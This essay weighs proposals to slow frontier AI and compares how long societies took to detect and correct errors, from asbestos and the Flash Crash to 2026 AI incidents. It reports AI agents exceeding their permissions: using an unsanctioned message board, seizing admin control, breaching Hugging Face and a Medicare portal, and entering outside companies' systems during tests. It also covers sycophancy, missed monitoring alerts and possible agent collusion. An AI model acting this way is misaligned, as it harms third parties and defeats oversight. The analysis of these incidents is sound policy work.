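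*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, turns the earlier plan into principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### When extra time is worth most

Amodei thinks the pause many people demanded in 2023 would have achieved little. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about systems that can. He thinks today's models provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

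Carlsmith also argues that the value of extra time depends on how people can use it. In a later essay on restraint, he says human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, and wants much of the extra time to go to alignment research by AI. This favours slowing down in his "sweet spot", when AI can already do that research but cannot yet overpower people. If AI would take 12 months to pass through this period at the present pace, a fourfold acceleration would cut that to three. Restraint during this period would lengthen it, rather than mainly delay it as restraint years earlier would.

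Some arguments favour starting sooner. Carlsmith notes that the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI spreads the relevant skills, which would make a later pause more dangerous to live through. People also need time to negotiate a slowdown and build ways to verify it, and they may not recognise the best point to slow down when they reach it.

Carlsmith offers a rough way to judge how long a slowdown should last. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks the first few years could easily achieve this, because researchers would make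 the easiest discoveries first. Once another year would lower the risk by less than this, waiting would do more harm than good. He therefore criticises advocates who would continue a pause until someone could formally prove that AI was safe.

### How much the pauses of 2026 bought

Companies and governments held AI back in 2026. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after US officials examined its capabilities. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

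Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and was not reacting to an incident. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

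These measures may delay AI progress by much less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the acceleration. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, even on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but a two-month delay would be little help to a regulator that takes a year to respond.

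In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that companies must stop because nobody knows how near the danger is. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days in total.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a pause took place. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay was probably real, since Anthropic had disclosed it in an October investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic released two new models in November, so the pause did not slow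 its product releases in the short term.

Evaluators inside the companies could settle such doubts. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. But the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Rivals who may not slow

The companies' pauses were short partly because each company fears its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among the companies that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

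Carlsmith thinks the contest between countries may be less hopeless than that. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose a government values a surviving world at 100 if it leads, 50 if its rival leads and 75 if they share influence, and values extinction at zero. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The government's expected results are then as follows.

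| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government slows | 67.5 | 20 |
| Government rushes | 50 | 35 |

The government does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the two countries could settle into either mutual restraint or a race, depending on what each expects of the other. A credible sign of restraint from one can therefore make the other more willing to slow. But if the government considered a world led by its rival worthless, and shared influence worth only 50, slowing together would be worth 45 to it and rushing alone would be worth 50. It would then rush whatever the rival did. It would also rush if it thought the danger of extinction was negligible.

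The first official reactions to Amodei's September essay leaned toward a race rather than a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps them exchange warnings but does not slow AI development.

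Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead while slowing down by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of American models. Zvi agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is at most the low end of the "year or two" he hopes to gain. To gain more time without falling behind, the United States would have to slow China too, through an agreement or export controls, and the Global Times's reaction suggests that the controls make an agreement harder to reach.

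Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but no faster than needed to stay ahead.

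An agreement might also become harder to enforce over time. Governments can watch large data centres, but better algorithms let a secret project reach the same performance with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms too, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

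### What slowing could cost

Even a slowdown that everyone observed would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Slower progress would also delay AI tools that find and repair errors, which is the danger Deutsch sees in holding back discovery. A narrow slowdown does less harm, because people can keep using existing models, and Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment and security.

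People also have to use the time gained to correct errors. Amodei would use it to research alignment and what happens inside models, and to test models more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants the public to have time to deliberate, but Congress can take several years to pass a law, longer than the year or two gained. Unless it legislates unusually quickly, developers would benefit most from the extra time. Amodei therefore urges companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

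On the same day as Amodei's sequel, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety measures improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the proposal relies on agreement among laboratories and does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would put such powers in law, which makes them easier to enforce but gives officials more power to misuse.

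Amodei would let the government block models only if they pose one of four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and would add protections against political favouritism. Lifland expects disputed decisions even with these limits, but prefers them to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

The danger of abuse is greater between countries. Carlsmith points out that an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft, so a national AI regulator need not control powerful AI. No such neutral body exists for the United States and China, and each would fear that international inspectors might leak its secrets to the other. A single joint project, or one country strong enough to impose restraint on everyone else, would avoid that difficulty by concentrating power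 over AI. Ruling out secret research on algorithms would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting their powers to expire.

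## How long detection and correction have taken in recorded cases

Whether an extra year or two would be enough depends on how long society takes to correct errors now. In recorded cases, the response delay has ranged from about five days to a century.

| Case | Harm began | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Response | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | By 1898 | A factory inspector, 1898 | 1898 | Decision to ban white asbestos, 1998 | Deciding |
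| Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI, by February 2026 | 23 February 2026 | OpenAI calls for its retirement, same day | Noticing |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI, by 27 April | 29 April | Rollback, 28–29 April | Noticing |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | – | Noticing or disclosing |
| Google's evaluation incidents | May 2026 | By September | September | – | Noticing or disclosing |
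| Medicare portal access | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | To the agency 10 September; to the public 24 September | Repairs under way by 14 September | Noticing |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Shutdowns, 20–29 July | Acting on earlier signals |

The Medicare dates are Australian. In the United States it was still 18 June when the breach happened.

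### Old hazards with early warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* cites Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured people wherever it hung in the air of a workroom, and that its particles were sharp and jagged like glass under a microscope. In 1998 Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last kind still legal there, and the European Union did the same a year later.

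Finding the cause took little of that century. Gee and Greenberg's case study, *Asbestos*, opens with a 1934 quotation from Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed". The decision to ban white asbestos came 64 years later. Britain had regulated dust in asbestos factories since 1931, but the rules, like Alabama's liability law, were too weak for the problem.

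Even the ban could not quickly reduce asbestos disease. According to *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight*, a country's cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, peak 50 to 60 years after its asbestos imports do. Imports to the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, so cases there should peak between about 2025 and 2035. In *The Precautionary Principle*, a review on an anti-asbestos campaign's website, Kazan-Allen expects asbestos disease to have killed 500,000 people in six West European countries by 2029.

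Governments acted much faster on CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed a treaty to cut production in 1987. The hole was hard to dispute, few companies made the gases, and substitutes were feasible.

One famous hazard may not show how long regulators usually take. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the workplace safety agency OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. A quarter took ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, which adds that OSHA took 50 per cent longer than the Environmental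 Protection Agency.

People can die while a rule is pending. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that the US Chemical Safety Board had recommended a rule on combustible dust after a series of fatal factory explosions. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers, and three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule. A rule might not have prevented those explosions. Better detection could not have shortened this part of the delay, because OSHA already knew about the hazard.

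Experts and officials told the GAO that the causes included additional procedural requirements, shifting priorities and rigorous court review. Some of these steps help catch mistakes in the rules. Removing them would speed up OSHA's response to dangerous workplaces but might let through more bad rules. The delay from keeping them is tolerable when a hazard grows slowly, but a harm that doubled every year would grow about 215-fold over the average delay of 7 years and 9 months that the Senate witness gave.

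### Five days to withdraw a chatbot update

OpenAI corrected its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, far faster than any of these regulators acted. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. It made its first public statement late on 29 April, after widespread complaints from users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

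The repair was quick because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled the servers that ran the new one, so it didn't need a new law or thousands of offices to install an update. The same control had let the error reach every user within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a five-day delay could expose a very large number of people. Restoring the old model did not undo any decisions they had made on the new model's advice.

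Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. After the release, noticing the problem took longer than any other step, but heeding the testers would have prevented the harm altogether.

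### Signals before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 26 May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using an unplanned message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and fixed the faults they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

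Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and stopped them two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

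The two companies discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same incident. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to some Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It had shut down most of the models involved by 23 July, but did not find and stop one remaining version until 29 July.

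OpenAI took nine days to trace the breach, but 55 days passed between the first observation in May and the start of containment, most of them before Hugging Face suffered any harm. OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts and its staff investigated them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn about the message board or understand its importance until too late. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals. The delay therefore came mainly from working out what the signals meant and deciding how to respond.

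OpenAI's products include an automatic review system that the test environment lacked. OpenAI later ran this system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is some evidence that AI can shorten the response delay, but OpenAI ran the test after it knew what had happened and reported no figures on false alarms. If the system had also flagged thousands of harmless actions, the on-call staff would have had even more warnings to interpret.

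### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

Another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it got into the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days.

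The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff saw it nearly 36 hours later, in their daily check. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 24 September.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it found the breach while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face incident. The company had wanted to finish its investigation before telling the government, and now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A complete account is more useful to a victim than a partial one, but while OpenAI investigated, Services Australia could not fix a weakness it did not know about.

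If OpenAI had detected the breach instantly, the delay before the email would have been 29 days instead of 83. If it had detected the breach no earlier but reported it immediately, the delay would have been 54 days. The agency could have avoided both the detection and reporting delays by detecting the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face had. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also examine why its systems had missed the intrusion. The portal held statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records.

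Other developers' delays were of similar length, at roughly three or four months each for Anthropic and Google. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during tests in May. Google was at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case that year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a report on the Medicare breach. These dates do not show how much of the time the companies were unaware of the breaches and how much they spent investigating or keeping quiet.

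### Eighteen months with a faulty yardstick

Errors in measuring tools are harder to see, because people rely on those tools to find other errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after programmers screened the problems for unfair tests. Companies then used it for a year and a half to show how well their models could write code.

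OpenAI called for the benchmark's retirement on 23 February 2026, The Decoder reported. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. Because the faulty tests lowered scores, nobody could correct the results by simply adding points.

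Noticing the errors took longest in this case because models at first failed most of the problems, so a wrongly rejected solution was one failure among hundreds. Once models solved nearly everything else, the faulty problems made up much of what remained. Some errors in a test may therefore go unnoticed until the systems it measures are good enough to expose them, by which time people have relied on the scores for years. Even after OpenAI's announcement, more than six months passed before Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

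### Laws that apply years later

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law can take even when legislators start early. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added some during the negotiations, and those rules began to apply in August 2025.

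The duties for "high-risk" systems are taking longer. They were due to apply in August 2026 to AI used in areas such as hiring and policing, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as toys. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

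The EU AI Act took about 39 months to become law, and its high-risk duties will start 40 to 48 months after that. The first postponement of those duties alone lasts 16 months, more than twice the four to seven months by which open and Chinese models were trailing the leaders in mid-2026. This comparison is a little unfair to the legislators, who meant to prevent harm rather than respond to an existing error. Older laws on data protection and discrimination also continue to apply in the meantime. But the timetable shows that an early start may not be enough if officials then have to write standards for a changing technology.

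Australia responded to the Medicare breach much faster, at least in making recommendations. Its parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the breach. In October, less than three weeks after the public announcement of the breach, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI told the inquiry it would support compulsory incident reporting.

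By 10 November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI-related cyber risks. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements, and creates no new duty or starting date. It would therefore fail Liu's test for a substantive response. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. If the pattern of the AI Act holds, that law will not apply until some time after it passes.

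### Errors that nobody has found

Correction now seems to take days or months in the AI cases, but this is partly because slower cases have not had time to appear. Suppose half of all AI errors are detected after three months and half after three years. Someone who studies errors made six months ago will find only the first half and report an average delay of three months, although the true average is nineteen and a half months. Statisticians call this right truncation. If an AI error took as long to detect as the harm from asbestos did, it would not appear in any record from 2026.

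The older cases have the opposite bias, toward slow correction. For its report, the European Environment Agency asked experts to write case studies that dated the early warnings and analysed how people had used or ignored them. Such a collection is likely to include hazards that authorities neglected for decades and omit those they corrected quickly. Comparing asbestos with the GPT-4o update therefore exaggerates how much faster correction has become. GAO's average is a better baseline because it covers a whole agency over thirty years. But it counts only standards that OSHA finished, so the delay to the dust rule, which was still pending when the Senate committee met, does not lengthen it.

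Companies also decide themselves whether to disclose a breach by one of their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Even an outside review covers only what the company allows. OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the signals in May and June, which the public knows about because OpenAI described them itself.

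The sample omits harms that leave no records, such as a slow loss of professional skill. Even where logs exist, someone needs a reason to search them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old runs.

Compulsory reporting would reduce the bias from companies not disclosing errors, although it could not reveal errors the companies had missed. If companies had to search their records and report everything they found, the number of known incidents would rise. The average delay would probably also lengthen at first as old cases came to light, even if correction was getting faster.

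## What happened when automated markets outran their supervisors

Electronic stock markets have a longer and more complete record of fast errors than AI does. Exchanges log every trade, and programs were trading faster than people could follow long before ChatGPT existed. Two failures, in 2010 and 2012, did most of their damage within an hour.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down for the day fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. According to the summary of their report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the crash began when a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.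 The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

The program set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Its first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much. As these firms resold the contracts, often to one another, volume rose and the fund's program sold faster. The fund had once needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand, but this time it sold as many in 20 minutes.

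| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

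By the time the exchange's safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard stops a chain of automatic sales from pushing the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.5 per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

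CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but the order of events gives the claim some support. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold most of the rest afterwards, while the price was rising. The crash therefore resulted more from a shortage of buyers than from the size of the sale. We can't tell from one episode whether the buyers would have come back without a pause, since the low price also gave them a reason to buy.

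Trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Orders then matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Sales at half the normal price fell short of that threshold and were not cancelled.

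The steep part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes, too short for a committee to meet. Regulators took twelve days to produce preliminary findings (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). The full report (CFTC and SEC, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010) is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The exchange's pause took effect long before anyone found the cause, because it required only a price and a limit.

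Kirilenko and colleagues later studied every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these traders' buying and selling was related to price movements in the same way during the crash as before it. The traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing each program separately might therefore have revealed nothing wrong with the high-frequency traders, since the danger came from how their ordinary behaviour combined with a very large sale.

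### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had a much simpler cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to an update of the program that sent the firm's orders to market. In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

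The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the remaining code. The update reused the signal that had once activated that code. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders without counting the shares already traded.

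Knight had received warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old code and reported an error. Staff had time to act before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor gave an alarm. Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

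Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of the malfunction. Like the stock in Wiener's bottle factory, the loss became ruinous without compounding. Knight could have disconnected the system at any time, but it had no procedure specifying when staff should do so.

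An SEC rule adopted in November 2010, and in force for about a year before the accident, required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed set financial limits. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send erroneous orders too. More than 14 months after the accident, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

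### Halts, and the rush to beat them

Regulators moved faster after the Flash Crash. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash and well before the full report, the SEC approved a trial of automatic trading halts for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop nationwide for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the trial to more shares and approved clearer rules for cancelling trades.

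Price bands, which came later, follow a share's average price over the preceding five minutes and typically let the price move 5 per cent above or below that average. If the price leaves the band, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands themselves later needed correction. Xiong (2024) finds that an amendment dramatically reduced unnecessary pauses from July 2016, six years after the crash.

Researchers disagree about how well such pauses work. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared American pauses with similar price moves before the rules existed. They found that pauses helped traders work out what a share was worth, but prices were more volatile and shares harder to trade afterwards.

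Kasahara and Yamada (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, a study of the 500 most valuable firms listed in Tokyo. The exchange there pauses trading in a share when its price moves by a set amount in yen, so the percentage move that triggers a pause depends on the share's price. They used these differences to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the turmoil that caused it. Pauses made prices less volatile, because other traders used the time to place orders in the opposite direction.

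The Tokyo method shows cause more convincingly because it does not compare two periods between which the market may have changed. But most of the pauses it covers came at the morning opening, not during a crash. The pauses also helped less for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling. A pause helps most when traders are willing to take the other side of a trade, and few may be willing to do so in a general panic.

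Halts can also bring on the fall they are meant to stop. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it starts, which pushes the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model of a market-wide halt. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen and colleagues then checked the model against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose at an accelerating rate as the market approached the threshold.

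In January 2016 China began halting all stock trading whenever the market fell 5 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the United States. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts slowed the market in finding the right price and made it more volatile.

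However, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found no magnet effect. Global Trading reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found evidence against a magnet effect in American market-wide halts. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices fell faster as they neared the limit, but in most cases trading volume dropped and the market became more stable.

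These results are hard to reconcile because a market nearing its limit has usually had very bad news, which would unsettle prices even if there were no halts. The length of the halt may matter too, since investors have less to fear from a break of a few minutes than from losing the rest of the day. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, advises regulators to set wider limits in more volatile markets and to look for signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices. He saw no obvious signs of dysfunction before the four American halts of March 2020, so the market may have been working properly as investors reacted to the pandemic.

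### AI agents as traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that their owners had written. Central banks now want to know what would happen if trading firms used AI agents that chose their own strategies. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was simulating whether such agents would "herd", selling together and deepening a market fall, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank is also exploring whether agents would herd less if their objectives included public policy goals, The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* reports.

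That month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but the risk could rise rapidly. By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effects on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Its November assessment examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). None of these warnings and simulations reports a crash caused by AI agents.

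Existing trading halts would also apply to AI agents, because an exchange can pause trading without knowing who or what is placing the orders. But if most agents reached the same conclusion from the same information, few would be ready to buy when trading resumed. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, has also warned that agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion could keep prices slightly wrong for months without any sudden move to trigger a halt.

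Legal powers can also go unused. Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in April that the finance ministry would not commit to using existing powers to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers by the end of 2026.

### What made correction possible

Markets recovered from the Flash Crash quickly because of several conditions that many other uses of AI lack.

| Condition | In share trading | In other uses of AI |
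|---|---|---|
| A fast, agreed measure of trouble | Prices and positions, updated continuously | Bad medical advice or unfair hiring may take months to show |
| Someone able to stop the activity | An exchange can halt trading; a broker can disconnect | A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but cannot recall published weights |
| A way to undo the result | Exchanges can cancel trades the same day | Nobody can undo a leak of private records or an injury |
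| A cheap pause | Five seconds without trades costs little | A hospital that depends on a program may be unable to work without it |

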